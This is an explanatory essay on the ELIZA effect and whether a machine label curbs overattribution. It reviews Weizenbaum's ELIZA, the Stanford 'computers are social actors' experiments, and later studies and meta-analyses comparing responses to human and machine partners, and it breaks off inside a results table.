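# Does knowing that one is talking to a machine keep people from crediting it with too much understanding?

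## What it means to know one is talking to a machine

ELIZA was a computer program that held typed conversations in English. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote it in the mid-1960s. Its best-known set of rules, DOCTOR, produced replies in the manner of a psychotherapist. Some users confided in it as if it understood them, apparently including people who knew it was a program. This tendency is now called the ELIZA effect. The obvious remedy is to tell people plainly that they are talking to a machine. Researchers disagree about how much this helps, partly because "knowing" that one is talking to a machine can mean several things, as can crediting it with too much understanding.

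### How ELIZA produced a reply

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, traced how the program handled the sentence "You are very helpful". The program scanned the sentence from left to right, looking up each word in a small dictionary of keywords (the largest Weizenbaum had tried held about fifty) and replacing "you" with "I", which gave "I are very helpful". Because "you" was a keyword, the program then tried the patterns listed under it. The first required the words "I remind you of" and did not match. The second required "I are", with anything before or after, and matched. The program split the sentence into four parts: an empty one, "I", "are" and "very helpful". It then added the fourth part to the words "What makes you think I am", which came from a template attached to the pattern, and replied "What makes you think I am very helpful".

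If the user had paid a second compliment of the same form, the program would have used the next template on the list, "Does it please you to believe I am", so it did not repeat itself until the list ran out. When a sentence had no keyword, the program replied with a stock remark such as "Please go on", or sometimes with a reworked piece of something the user had typed earlier. It would have processed a nonsense word in place of "helpful" in the same way, because none of these steps depended on the word's meaning. Even the sympathetic reply in ELIZA's most famous conversation, "I am sorry to hear you are depressed", came from a template for sentences in which "I am" preceded "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" or "sick".

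ELIZA's role as a therapist made its lack of knowledge hard to notice. Weizenbaum pointed out that if a patient mentions a boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for saying this, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. ELIZA's users made the same assumption and supplied the missing knowledge and insight themselves, though a run of replies that made no sense could destroy the impression that the program understood them.

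### The secretary

The story that made the effect famous comes from Weizenbaum's *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967). Weizenbaum's secretary, who had long watched the work on ELIZA, asked to try the program. "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine," Weizenbaum wrote, but after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. He took this as evidence of how well the program kept up the illusion of understanding. In a 1976 book, he went further and wrote of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Berry and Ciston, 2024).

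The episode is weak evidence for that. Nobody recorded what the secretary thought the program understood. In a recording that the podcast 99% Invisible broadcast in 2019, Weizenbaum recalled looking over her shoulder as she typed. DOCTOR's users were also instructed to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist. Someone typing about a private trouble while her employer stands behind her has good reason to want him to leave, whatever she thinks of the program. People also keep their diaries private without thinking that a diary understands them.

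The details also differ between tellings. In the 1967 version the secretary asks to use the program, while in the recording Weizenbaum invites her. Later writers have often merged her with the unnamed "young lady" of the published conversation. Berry and Ciston found from archive copies that someone had tidied that conversation before publication. They also wondered whether she was a composite of several users, but by August 2024 they were confident that they had her name.

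*I know very well, but all the same…* (4TU.Ethics and Technology, 2026), a post on the blog of an ethics centre belonging to a federation of Dutch universities, uses the secretary to argue that knowing how the machine works is necessary but does not protect people, because the trouble often lies in what they desire. That may well be true of attachment to chatbots, but the secretary is a poor test of it because "she knew" leaves open exactly what she knew.

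### Four things "knowing" can mean

In the weakest sense, knowing that one is talking to a machine means having been told so. A machine label is a statement that a person's partner, or the author of a text, is a machine. This kind of knowledge is the easiest to study because an experimenter can give or withhold the label.

People who are told they are talking to a machine may not believe it. Weizenbaum reported in 1966 that some of ELIZA's users were "very hard to convince" that it was not human. His paper gives no count or procedure, so we cannot tell how common this was. If a label has no effect in a later experiment, one explanation is that participants did not believe it. A careful experimenter therefore asks them afterwards what they thought they had been talking to.

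A person can also believe that they are talking to a machine and then stop thinking about it. Keeping a fact in mind during a conversation takes some effort, and Weizenbaum's instructions for DOCTOR worked against it by telling first-time users to pretend that they were conversing with a psychiatrist and under no circumstances to leave that role. These users could have told anyone who asked that they were talking to a machine, and still have typed their next sentence without thinking about that fact. The theory that people apply social rules to computers without reflection is a claim about such lapses. They are hard to measure, because asking people what they are talking to reminds them of the answer.

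Understanding how the system works takes more than knowing that it is a machine. The secretary had watched a man write a program for months, but that did not mean she knew its rules. In 1966 Weizenbaum expected this deeper knowledge to be decisive. Once a program's inner workings are explained plainly enough, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer moves it from the shelf marked intelligent to the shelf for curios. The paper set out to explain ELIZA in this way. With fifty keywords and a printed list of templates, a patient reader could work out the replies by hand. Explaining a language model, an AI system trained on text to produce text, may not have the same effect, but an experiment can test whether it does.

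A person can fail to know in one of these senses and still know in the others. A programmer who could recite the program's rules might forget them in the middle of a conversation, while a user with no idea of the rules might remember throughout that they are talking to a machine. Anyone who claims that people "knew and were fooled anyway" needs to specify which kind of knowledge those people had.

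### What people attribute, and how researchers measure it

The things people credit a machine with are just as varied. Understanding means grasping what someone has said to it, and competence means getting things right in some subject. A trustworthy machine will not mislead its user or pass on a confidence. Crediting a machine with feeling means believing there is some sympathy behind "I am sorry to hear". People credit things with different combinations of these. Most would credit a pocket calculator with competence at sums and nothing else, and a dog with feeling but not with competence in a subject such as law.

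Rating scales are the most direct measure. Participants mark, say from 1 to 7, how far they agree that the system understood them, and separate items can cover feeling or competence. The ratings are hard to interpret because participants may use the words loosely. Drivers say that a car dislikes cold mornings without having any view on whether it has feelings, and a participant who gives ELIZA a 5 for understanding may mean only that its replies fitted the conversation.

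Researchers can avoid problems of wording by recording behaviour, such as how politely people type, how much they disclose, or whether they ask a bystander to leave. But behaviour has many causes, as the secretary's request did.

Reliance is the narrower behaviour of acting on a system's output, as distinct from saying that one trusts it. In a typical design, a participant gives an answer, sees the system's answer, and may then revise. The experimenter measures how often, or how far, the participant moves towards the system's answer. Someone who distrusts a system may still use its answer because checking would take an hour. Reliance is evidence of how competent and trustworthy people think a system is, but almost no evidence of whether they credit it with feeling. A label that lowered ratings of a chatbot's warmth might therefore not change how often people follow its advice.

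### How much credit is too much

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, whom Berry and Ciston quote, described the ELIZA effect as reading "far more understanding than is warranted" into words that a computer strings together. "Warranted" is hard to define here. If the standard is whether a machine really understands, nobody can say who is mistaken until philosophers settle what real understanding is.

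Weizenbaum's standard was more practical. He argued in 1966 that the crucial test of understanding is whether one can draw valid conclusions from what one hears, not whether one can keep a conversation going. If a user mentions being unmarried and later speaks of his wife, for example, a system that had followed him should infer that he is widowed or divorced, or perhaps confused. DOCTOR discarded nearly all its input, and its rules would typically answer a first mention of "my wife" with "Tell me more about your family", whatever the user had typed before. A year later Weizenbaum added that no test of understanding is absolutely reliable even between two people, and that anyone who speaks of a machine's understanding must mean understanding "limited by some objective".

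This suggests a definition that avoids metaphysics. Overattribution is crediting a system with more of a capacity than its performance on further cases supports. A user who, after talking to DOCTOR, expects it to notice the contradiction about the wife has overattributed, and typing one more sentence would show it. The definition suits competence best. It covers understanding as far as understanding affects what a system can do, and trustworthiness as far as later conduct reveals it. It is close to useless for feeling, since it is unclear what further performance would confirm a feeling.

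People can also credit a machine with too little understanding. By 1967 Weizenbaum had replaced the first ELIZA with a second program of the same name, which could calculate and remember. When a user asked for the area of a ball of radius 10, it checked whether to treat the ball as a sphere, then correctly gave 1256.6. Once a user had told it that a globe is a sphere, it calculated the globe's area without checking. A user who had realized that DOCTOR only echoed, and assumed the same of the new program, would have underestimated it. Knowing that both programs were machines would not have corrected this mistake.

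### What it would mean for knowledge to protect

If both errors count, then protection cannot just mean that people think less of machines. Signal detection theory, which researchers developed in the 1950s for problems such as picking out a radar echo from noise, gives a way to state the difference. Suppose a person sees a series of answers from a system, some right and some wrong, and accepts or rejects each one. Let H be the share of right answers that the person accepts and F the share of wrong answers that the person accepts. Discrimination, which is how well a judge tells good answers from bad ones, is then

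d' = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into standard-deviation units on a bell curve: z of 50% is 0, and z of 90% is about 1.28, because 90% of a bell curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its middle. The picture behind the formula is that every answer strikes the judge as more or less convincing, and that right answers are more convincing on average. d' is the distance between the two averages, on the assumption that impressions of right and of wrong answers are bell-shaped and equally spread out. A judge who accepts both kinds equally often has a d' of zero.

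The acceptance threshold, a separate quantity, is how convincing an answer must be before the judge accepts it, whether it is right or wrong. A common measure is −½[z(H) + z(F)], which is zero for a neutral judge and negative for one who leans towards accepting.

A hypothetical judge who accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones has a d' of about 1.03. If a machine label lowers those shares to 80% and 42%, the threshold measure rises from −0.77 to −0.32, but d' barely changes, at about 1.04. The judge has become warier and rejects more right and wrong answers alike, but is no better at telling them apart. The label would protect the judge if it instead left acceptance of right answers at 90% and cut acceptance of wrong ones to 30%, which would raise d' to about 1.81.

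| Invented judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | Mistakes per 1,000 answers if 500 are right | Mistakes per 1,000 answers if 900 are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No label | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | 350 | 150 |
| Label, warier only | 80% | 42% | 1.04 | 310 | 222 |
| Label, better at judging | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | 200 | 120 |

A mistake here is either accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one. When the system is often wrong, wariness alone reduces mistakes from 350 to 310. When the system is right nine times in ten, wariness increases mistakes, because the judge rejects 90 more right answers and accepts only 18 fewer wrong ones. With these figures, wariness starts to do more harm than good when the system is right about 64% of the time. Telling right answers from wrong ones more accurately reduces mistakes in both cases.

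A study that recorded only how often people accepted the machine's answers could not distinguish the two labelled judges. When half the answers are right and half are wrong, the warier judge accepts 61% of them overall and the better judge 60%. To distinguish the judges, the experimenter needs many right answers and many wrong ones, must know beforehand which are which, and must count how often each kind is accepted.

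## The view that social responses to machines are automatic

Weizenbaum asked DOCTOR's first users to pretend that they were talking to a psychiatrist. In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University argued that people need no such prompting to treat computers socially. In their experiments, experienced computer users rated a computer more kindly when that same computer asked for the rating, and worked harder for a computer that had helped them. Participants denied such behaviour when asked about it afterwards. From these results the researchers developed the social-actors account, often called CASA (for "computers are social actors"), which holds that people apply social rules to computers without reflection. If that is right, a machine label can do little, because people already know that they are using a machine and don't apply that knowledge.

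### Why knowledge should make no difference

In *The Media Equation* (1996), Reeves and Nass argue that people respond socially to machines because of how the brain evolved. For nearly all of the 200,000 years that humans have existed, they say, anything that behaved socially was a person, so an immediate social response was the right one. In their view, brains that evolved under those conditions still respond this way, a habit they sum up as "When in doubt, treat it as human."

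The response starts with a social cue, a feature such as language, voice, praise or turn-taking that normally signals a person. *The media equation and team formation* (Johnson and Gardner, 2007) lists several cues that computers give: they use words, react to what the user did earlier, and do jobs that people used to do. A cue brings to mind a familiar social script, which draws attention to some facts and away from others, including the fact that the partner is a machine.

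Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, called such behaviour mindless, following the psychologist Ellen Langer. A response is mindless when a cue triggers it without the person considering what they believe about the cue's source. Nass and Moon described politeness and returning favours as overlearned, meaning that people have practised them so often that they no longer have to think about them.

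Supporters of the account can therefore grant that a person has read the label, believes it, and even knows how to program. They deny only that the person is using this knowledge when responding. This leads to the bold prediction that age, education and experience with computers should not matter. Reeves and Nass accepted this prediction. They wrote of the tendency to respond socially to machines that "thinking will not make it go away", and reported finding it in every group they tested, including children, students, business people and technology experts.

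Reeves and Nass accepted that people can treat a machine as a mere tool if they concentrate on doing so, but thought this was hard to keep up and tended to fail when people were tired or busy. They compared it to repeating "it's only a movie" during a frightening film, which relieves the fear but makes the plot hard to follow. On this reasoning, a reminder that one is talking to a machine would help only while the person kept attending to it.

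The evidence that age and experience are irrelevant was weaker than the wording suggests. Chiasson (2004), in a thesis at the University of Saskatchewan, wrote that it was still unknown whether the findings applied to children. Johnson and Gardner reported that in their earlier study with a third colleague, flattery from a computer worked on experienced users but not on inexperienced ones. The experienced users tended to believe that the computer was telling the truth, and they rated its performance more highly. This contradicts both the claim that experience makes no difference and the more common expectation, which Johnson and Gardner found in an informal survey, that experience protects people. They suggested that experienced users pay less attention to what they are doing and so respond more mindlessly, but warned that there was very little evidence about this.

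### How this differs from anthropomorphism

The account holds that people respond socially to computers automatically, not that they think computers are human, though the two claims are easy to confuse. The summary of Nass's 1992 talk, *Computers Are Social Actors*, did describe the results as showing that "computer-sophisticated individuals exhibit anthropomorphism". But by 1996 he and Reeves were calling anthropomorphism rare and denying that it explained their findings. Nass and Moon later defined it as a sincere belief that a computer warrants human treatment.

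A plainly worded label might correct someone who sincerely believes that a computer has feelings, because that belief is a factual mistake. It has no such mistake to correct in someone who responds mindlessly.

The Stanford researchers also distinguished the responses they found from shouting at a car. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) pointed out that such outbursts are brief, that people are aware of them, and that habits like naming one's car vary a great deal from person to person. The responses in their experiment lasted for a session of about 50 minutes and followed a pattern the researchers had predicted, and the participants did not notice them. Affection for a familiar object could not explain the responses either, since the participants had no history with the computers they used.

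### Replacing a person with a computer

Reeves and Nass described their method as a recipe. The researcher takes a published finding about how people treat each other, such as that people like those who praise them, even when the praise is undeserved. The researcher then replaces one of the people with a computer, which gives the prediction that people will like computers that flatter them. To test it, the researcher makes the same change to the original experiment, so that a human tutor becomes a computer tutor, then runs it and analyses the results by the original's standards. The last step is to work out what the results imply for theory and for the design of machines. By 1996 Reeves and Nass had counted thirty-five such studies, some of them about pictures and television.

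This method takes its predictions from earlier research on people, which makes it harder to invent a theory to suit the results. But most of the experiments included no group who dealt with a human being under the same conditions, so a social response to a computer would count as a success even if it were much weaker than the response to a person. As Johnson and Gardner noted, such experiments can show that responses to computers follow the same pattern as responses to people, but not how closely the two match.

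### The politeness experiment

The best-known application of the recipe started from a rule of manners. Ed Koch, when he was mayor of New York, liked to ask people "How am I doing?" Reeves and Nass observed that most people would give the mayor a kinder answer than they would give a pollster who rang that evening with the same question, and that answers to the mayor would vary less. Replacing both questioners with computers gave the prediction that people would rate a computer more favourably, and more uniformly, when it asked the questions itself than when another computer did.

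The procedure went as follows:

1. **Tutoring.** A computer presented twenty facts about American life, such as the percentage of teenagers who kiss on a first date. After each fact, participants indicated how much they already knew about it. The experimenter had told them that the computer would use these answers to choose further facts. In reality everyone saw the same facts in the same order, and the story served to make the session feel interactive.
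2. **Test.** The computer set twelve multiple-choice questions, supposedly drawn at random from 5,000. Again everyone received the same ones.
3. **Scoring.** The computer told every participant that eight of the twelve answers were correct. As it went through the questions it displayed praise for its own teaching, with lines such as "this computer performed extremely well". This made it obvious what a polite reply would be.
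4. **Evaluation.** Participants rated the sessions on a list of adjectives. Some did so on the computer that had taught them, and others on an identical computer elsewhere.

The designers had left out most of what might make a machine seem human. The program used text and buttons, had no face or voice, and never used the word "I".

People rated the computer that had taught them more positively when they answered on that computer than when they answered on a different one. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, reports the original figures. With ten people in each condition, an index of positivity averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on a different one. The ratings also varied less from person to person on the same computer, with an average standard deviation per adjective of 2.0, compared with 2.5 on a different one.

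The journal version, *Are people polite to computers?* by Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), describes thirty participants in three groups, one of which answered on paper. That group, too, gave lower and more varied ratings than the people who answered on the computer that had taught them. The pattern was the same for another thirty people in a version with spoken words. *The Media Equation* describes the work slightly differently, with twenty-two people in the first experiment and the paper questionnaire in a separate one.

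The choice of computer accounted for an estimated 36% of the variation in the index, a very large effect for such a small change in procedure, but with only ten people per condition the estimate is imprecise. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about 0.4 to 1.8 points. With groups this small, two averages must differ by nearly a full standard deviation to reach statistical significance, so significant results from such experiments tend to exaggerate the size of the difference. Heyselaar calculated that a test would need 64 people per condition to have a good chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, and a direct replication on roughly that scale found no difference.

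The experiment also did not rule out another explanation. Everyone in the comparison groups had to move from the teaching computer to another machine or a sheet of paper before giving any ratings. The interruption may have made them less enthusiastic or weakened the effect of the praise they had just read. The experiment had no group that left the computer and then came back to it, which would have helped to separate this possibility from politeness.

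### Favours, flattery and voices

Other experiments of the 1990s also support the account, and some measured more than ratings. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, measured how much work people would do for a computer. They assigned 76 people at random to four groups. Each person first used a computer for what appeared to be a web search, and it supplied either very useful or mediocre information. Each was then invited to help either the same computer or an identical one build a colour palette by comparing colours on the screen, and could stop at any time. Among those who had received good help, people who stayed at the same computer made 11.0 comparisons on average and spent 104 seconds on the task, while people who moved made 5.9 comparisons and spent 60 seconds. After mediocre help, those who stayed did less accurate work than those who moved, which Fogg and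 Nass interpreted as retaliation.

This result is hard to explain as a loose use of words on a rating scale, because the participants gave up their time. It shares a gap with the politeness experiment, since changing computers could itself make people less willing to continue. But that would not explain why people who had received poor help did better work if they switched computers.

In Fogg and Nass's *Silicon sycophants* (1997), 41 people worked with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or neutral feedback. The flattered participants knew that the praise had nothing to do with how well they had done. Compared with people who received neutral feedback, they still reported a better mood, rated their own performance more highly and thought better of the computer. Their responses resembled those of people who received sincere praise. Enjoying empty praise is not an error, but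 concluding from it that one has done well is, and the participants' knowledge should have prevented that.

Other studies examined who or what people take to be speaking. Nass, Steuer, Tauber and colleagues (1993), in *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia*, found that computer-literate people considered a computer's praise more valid and friendlier when the computer praised another computer than when it praised itself, much as they would discount a person's boasting. They also treated different voices as different agents. Nass, Moon and Green (1997) removed every suggestion of gender except the voice from a set of computers, tested 40 people for three gender stereotypes, and found all three. For example, people thought a tutor with a female voice was more informative about love and relationships, and less informative about technology, than one with a male voice.

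Nobody had misled these participants about where the voices came from, but the voices were recordings of real men and women, so participants who responded to a speaker's gender were not responding purely to a machine. The finding may also depend on the period or the technology. Jones and Zellou tested the idea again in *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor*, using a tutoring app and commercial synthetic voices, and found that accent affected social responses but gender did not.

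None of these samples was large. The reciprocity experiment had 19 people per group and the flattery experiment about 14. Consistent results across thirty-five studies are less likely to be due to chance than the result of any one study, provided that few unsuccessful attempts went unreported. But most of the work came from one laboratory, and consistent results from one laboratory are weaker evidence than agreement among several.

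### The argument from denial

After the politeness experiment, Reeves and Nass explained their prediction to the participants. Every participant said confidently that they had not changed their ratings to be polite to a computer, and never would. The participants used computers daily, and many wrote programs. Reeves and Nass had picked them because they were the least likely to think that a computer has feelings.

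The participants believed that politeness to a computer was pointless, yet their ratings followed the rules of politeness. The two researchers' main conclusion was that this belief did not control the participants' behaviour, and that the participants could not have been aware of the behaviour, since they sincerely denied it.

The denials are some evidence against the explanations that participants thought the computer had feelings or were playing along for fun. If either were true, at least a few would probably have mentioned it, although sparing a computer's feelings is embarrassing to admit. The denials are much weaker evidence that a social rule caused the higher ratings. The effect was a difference between two groups, and each participant belonged to only one, so nobody could tell by introspection whether they would have given a lower rating at another desk. If participants had given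 higher ratings merely because they stayed in the same seat, they would have correctly denied being polite, and just as firmly.

The denials also don't show what participants were thinking while they gave their ratings, because the question came afterward and reminded them that they had been dealing with a computer.

### Were people responding to the programmer?

A person wrote the computer's words, including the line about performing extremely well, and a participant could reasonably be polite to that person without being confused about machines. On this explanation, the computer is only a medium, like a telephone, and the experiments show nothing more than ordinary politeness.

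Reeves and Nass had two replies to the objection that people were sparing the programmer's feelings. First, when they asked participants whether they had thought about the programmer, none said they had. Second, participants who had used two computers assumed that the same person had programmed both, so they should have been equally kind on either machine if they were sparing that person's feelings, and they were not. The second reply is better because it does not depend on people knowing why they behaved as they did.

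Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, then tested directly whether people respond socially to computers because they are thinking of the programmer. All the participants in their first study had the same interaction with a computer, but the researchers told one group that they were dealing with computers and the other that they were dealing with the programmers of the software. The two groups responded differently, which they should not have done if people think of the programmer anyway. A second study replaced the programmer with a "networker", an imagined person elsewhere, and the responses of the two groups again differed.

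This makes it unlikely that people ordinarily treat a computer as speaking for its programmer. They might still be vaguely aware that a person wrote the program, and more aware of it when an experimenter mentions it, but that is a much weaker explanation than the original one.

The same result is a problem for the social-actors account. Both groups received identical cues and differed only in what the researchers had told them about the source. If cues trigger social rules before people consult any belief about the source, what they were told should have had no effect. A defender could reply that the belief determines whether the rules apply to the machine or to a person behind it, and that people then follow them automatically. That position is coherent, but it concedes that knowledge about the source makes a difference, so a machine label could matter.

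### From good manners to understanding

Out of politeness, a person may praise the mayor to his face and then criticize him to a pollster, without having changed her mind. If the participants were polite in this sense, the high ratings they gave on the teaching computer were white lies, and the lower ratings they gave on the second computer were closer to what they thought. The experiment would then show that people treat a computer as though it could take offence, not that they overestimate what it can do.

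Participants did rate the sessions on some adjectives that concern ability, such as "competent", "knowledgeable" and "analytical". But the researchers combined these ratings with others for "warm", "fun" and "likable" into the single index, so the difference of 1.1 points is weak evidence about competence in particular.

The teammates experiment by Nass, Fogg and Moon comes closer to the question. Fifty-six students each ranked twelve objects by how important they would be for surviving in a desert, exchanged information about them with a computer, and then ranked them again. The experimenters told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that they would be evaluated only on their own work. They also varied the names, so that some students belonged to the "blue team" with the "blue computer" while others were a "blue individual" working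 with a "green computer".

Students who expected to receive the same evaluation as the computer rated its information as more relevant, helpful and insightful than the other students did, although the information was identical. They also moved their final rankings further towards the computer's, so they relied on its ranking as well as praising it. The ranking deserved neither, because the program used no knowledge of deserts and just applied a fixed rule to the student's own first ranking. For example, it moved the object that the student put second to fifth place.

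It is less clear whether the extra reliance was mindless. People who will share a mark with a partner have a practical reason to consider the partner's suggestions, whether the partner is a person or a program. The team name, which was closer to a purely social cue, had no detectable effect on anything the experimenters measured. Nass and his co-authors also conceded that all their ratings might reflect a single positive or negative feeling towards the computer, although most of the ratings were not highly correlated.

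Johnson and Gardner ran a similar experiment with sixty students and found the opposite result among experienced computer users. Those who had a computer on their team rated its information lower than other experienced users did, and moved their own rankings away from the computer's. Johnson and Gardner still counted this as a social response, comparing it to the "black sheep" effect, in which people judge a disappointing member of their own group more harshly than an outsider. They may be right, but if both more trust and less trust in a computer teammate can confirm the account, it predicts very little about whether people will credit a machine with too much understanding.

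In the teammates experiment, irrelevant features clearly changed people's opinion of a computer, but the ratings alone cannot show which group was mistaken. The students who thought less of the computer's information may have underrated sensible remarks about flashlights. To show that people credited the computer with too much understanding, the experimenters would have had to ask participants what they expected the computer to get right next, and then check. Neither this experiment nor the politeness experiment included such a test.

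## The view that people respond differently once told the partner is a machine

Most of the experiments behind the social-actors account had no group who dealt with a person, so they could not show whether people would have been politer to one. Researchers who added that comparison have often found that people respond differently when they believe their partner is a machine. The size of the difference depends on which response is measured, and some responses seem not to change at all.

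### Keeping the partner the same

To isolate the effect of what people believe about their partner, an experimenter can give everyone the same partner and vary only the description of it. If the replies are identical and the experimenter assigns the descriptions at random, any reliable difference between the groups comes from what they were led to believe. Pairing half the participants with a real person and half with a program would give little evidence of this effect, because if the first half talked more, the person might simply have been funnier or quicker.

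One of the two descriptions of the partner has to be false. Usually a program supplies the replies, and the experimenter tells half the participants that a person is typing them. Some of those participants see through this. Keeping them in the analysis weakens the measured effect of the label, but removing them takes the most suspicious people out of the "human" group and leaves their counterparts in the "machine" group.

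The design also compares a machine label with a human label rather than with no label. A gap between the groups could therefore arise because "machine" lowers people's opinion of the partner or because "human" raises it. When users already suspect they are talking to a chatbot, a notice confirming it would probably have a smaller effect than these experiments find.

### The threshold model

On the social-actors account, identical replies contain identical social cues, so the label should make little difference. The psychologist Jim Blascovich proposed in 2002 that it should matter for some machines and not for others. von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2010), in *It doesn't matter what you are!*, set out this theory, the threshold model of social influence, and then tested it. According to the model, people respond socially once they feel that they are communicating meaningfully with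 someone and sharing an experience with them. Two things contribute to that feeling: the belief that a human being controls the partner, and the realism of the partner's behaviour. In a simplified form, social influence occurs when

b + r ≥ t

where b is the strength of the belief in a human partner, r is the realism of the behaviour and t is the threshold. A strong belief is nearly enough by itself, so a crude cartoon figure can embarrass someone who thinks a colleague is moving it. If the person knows that software is moving the figure, b is low, and only very lifelike behaviour can make up for it.

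The model is mainly about deliberate responses. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, summarize it as predicting that automatic, low-level reactions should be the same whether people are told the partner is a human or a machine. The distance people keep from a figure in virtual reality may be one such reaction. Blascovich and two co-authors found in 2001 that people kept a normal distance from a software-controlled figure only if its eyes followed them.

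If the model is right, telling people whether their partner is a human or a machine affects their responses most when the machine is crude. The effect should shrink as machines become more lifelike, until it disappears.

### The desert conversations

Shechtman and Horowitz (2003), in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, ran the strict comparison at Stanford, where the social-actors account had originated. The 130 students who took part had scored clearly high or clearly low on an assertiveness questionnaire. They arrived in same-gender pairs and ranked the twelve objects of the desert survival exercise, which Nass and his colleagues had also used. The experimenter then told them to discuss their rankings over the network, either with "a computer program" or with "each other". Both groups then followed the same procedure, in which each student sat alone in a room, typed a comment about each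 object in turn, and got a reply after a delay.

The software chose each reply from a prepared table, checking only whether the partner's supposed ranking of the object was higher or lower than the student's. What the student had typed did not affect the choice. Some students received replies phrased as orders ("Put it higher"), and others received the same points phrased deferentially.

Students who believed their partner was human wrote longer comments than students who believed it was a program, averaging 34.9 words against 27.9, and spent longer writing them, 89 seconds against 72. Two coders who did not know what each student had been told about the partner guessed it correctly from the transcript 78.7% of the time. The coders then counted remarks that concerned the relationship more than the task, such as compliments, advice, deferential questions and insults. Students made an average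 of 11.9 such remarks when they thought the partner was human and 2.8 when they thought it was a program.

Assertive students made more friendly, commanding and deferential remarks than unassertive ones, but only when they thought their partner was human. When assertive students received bossy replies from a partner they thought was human, the conversation became a power struggle, and they made nearly three hostile remarks each on average. They made almost none when they thought the same replies came from a program.

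The fourfold difference in remarks is probably somewhat inflated. The coders based their categories on what had informed their guesses, and most of those guesses were right, so the categories tended to cover behaviour that separated the groups. The counts of words and seconds do not have this problem, and they show smaller differences, of a little over half a standard deviation. Disbelief cannot account for much, because Shechtman and Horowitz excluded only twelve people for doubting what they had been told, ten of them from the "human" group.

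These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people respond to cues without considering what they know, because the students evidently acted on the label as they typed. Still, a few students who were told that their partner was a computer thanked or complimented it. Shechtman and Horowitz suggested that mindless habit might produce a little social behaviour under both labels, and that the wish to build a relationship might add the rest when the partner seemed human, but they said that their experiment could not confirm this.

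The machine label made students much less sociable, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how expert they thought the partner was in desert survival. With about 65 students per label, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in these ratings, but probably not one as large as the difference in relationship remarks.

### The nodding listener

Testing the threshold model requires varying the partner's realism as well as its label. Von der Pütten and her colleagues did this with 83 adults in Los Angeles. An animated woman on a screen asked each participant three questions in a recorded voice, ending with "What has been the biggest disappointment in your life?" The experimenters told half the participants that the character was a software program that could see and hear them, and the other half that it copied the movements of another participant in a different room. In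 each group, the character nodded while some people spoke, but for others it only blinked, breathed and shifted its posture.

The threshold model predicted that people would respond less socially to the unresponsive character they believed was software than to any of the other three versions. von der Pütten and colleagues found no such pattern. The label affected one of the twenty measures in their main analysis. People who thought they had talked to software felt more scared or ashamed afterwards. Nodding affected three of the measures. People spoke 226 words on average to the nodding character and 119 to the one that didn't nod, and felt more mutual awareness with the nodding character. They also thought it weaker and more naive, perhaps because it had nodded at everything they said. The researchers rejected the threshold model and concluded that the partner's behaviour matters more than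 what people believe it to be, a conclusion close to the social-actors account.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. With twenty measures and the usual 5% standard of significance, chance would produce about one apparent effect of the label and one of nodding. A comparison of 41 people with 42 is likely to detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so the study could easily have missed moderate effects of the label. The paper also reports no check on whether people believed what the experimenters told them about the character.

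An effect as large as the one on students' remarks in the desert conversations should still have shown up. The task may explain why it did not. The experimenters asked participants to answer questions but not ask any, and the character never disagreed with them, so they had little occasion to flatter it, argue with it or defer to it.

### Combining the experiments

Small experiments can disagree by chance, which is one reason to pool them in a meta-analysis. *Avatars Versus Agents* (Fox, Ahn and colleagues, 2015) pooled such experiments and found that virtual characters had more social influence when people believed a human controlled them. Zhou and colleagues object that this analysis combined opinions, feelings, task performance and bodily reactions into one measure of "social influence". An average of all these responses cannot show which ones a label changes, and in the desert conversations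 it changed only some.

Felnhofer, Knaust, Weiss and colleagues (2023) later analysed different kinds of response separately in a meta-analysis of 20 immersive virtual reality studies with 911 participants. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. People had a stronger sense of being with a real social partner when they thought a human rather than a computer controlled the virtual figure (g = 0.65), and they evaluated the figure more favourably (g = 0.30). Their behaviour towards it did not differ reliably.

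The researchers concluded that the label affects deliberate responses but not automatic behaviour, as the threshold model would suggest. But much behaviour is not automatic. How far someone stands from a virtual figure may be automatic, but composing a compliment takes thought. This difference would explain why the label changed what students wrote in the desert conversations but had no reliable effect on behaviour in virtual reality.

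### Partners who perform equally well

Zhou and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They found 162 studies in which people interacted, or imagined interacting, with both a human and a machine, and the machine performed as well as the human. Their meta-analysis used 468 effect sizes from 146 of these studies and analysed 23 kinds of response separately. The table shows the results most relevant to what people attribute to a machine and how they treat it. A negative number means that people showed less of the response towards a machine than towards a human.

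| Response | Difference (g) | 95% interval | Studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crediting the partner with the capacity to act intentionally | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 | 11 |
| Helping or sharing with the partner | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Holding the partner responsible | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 | 12 |
| Rating the partner as competent | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 23 |
| Rating the partner as likeable | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 | 28 |
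| Saying that one trusts the partner | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |
| Acting on trust, for example by relying on the partner | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Disclosing personal information | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 | 9 |

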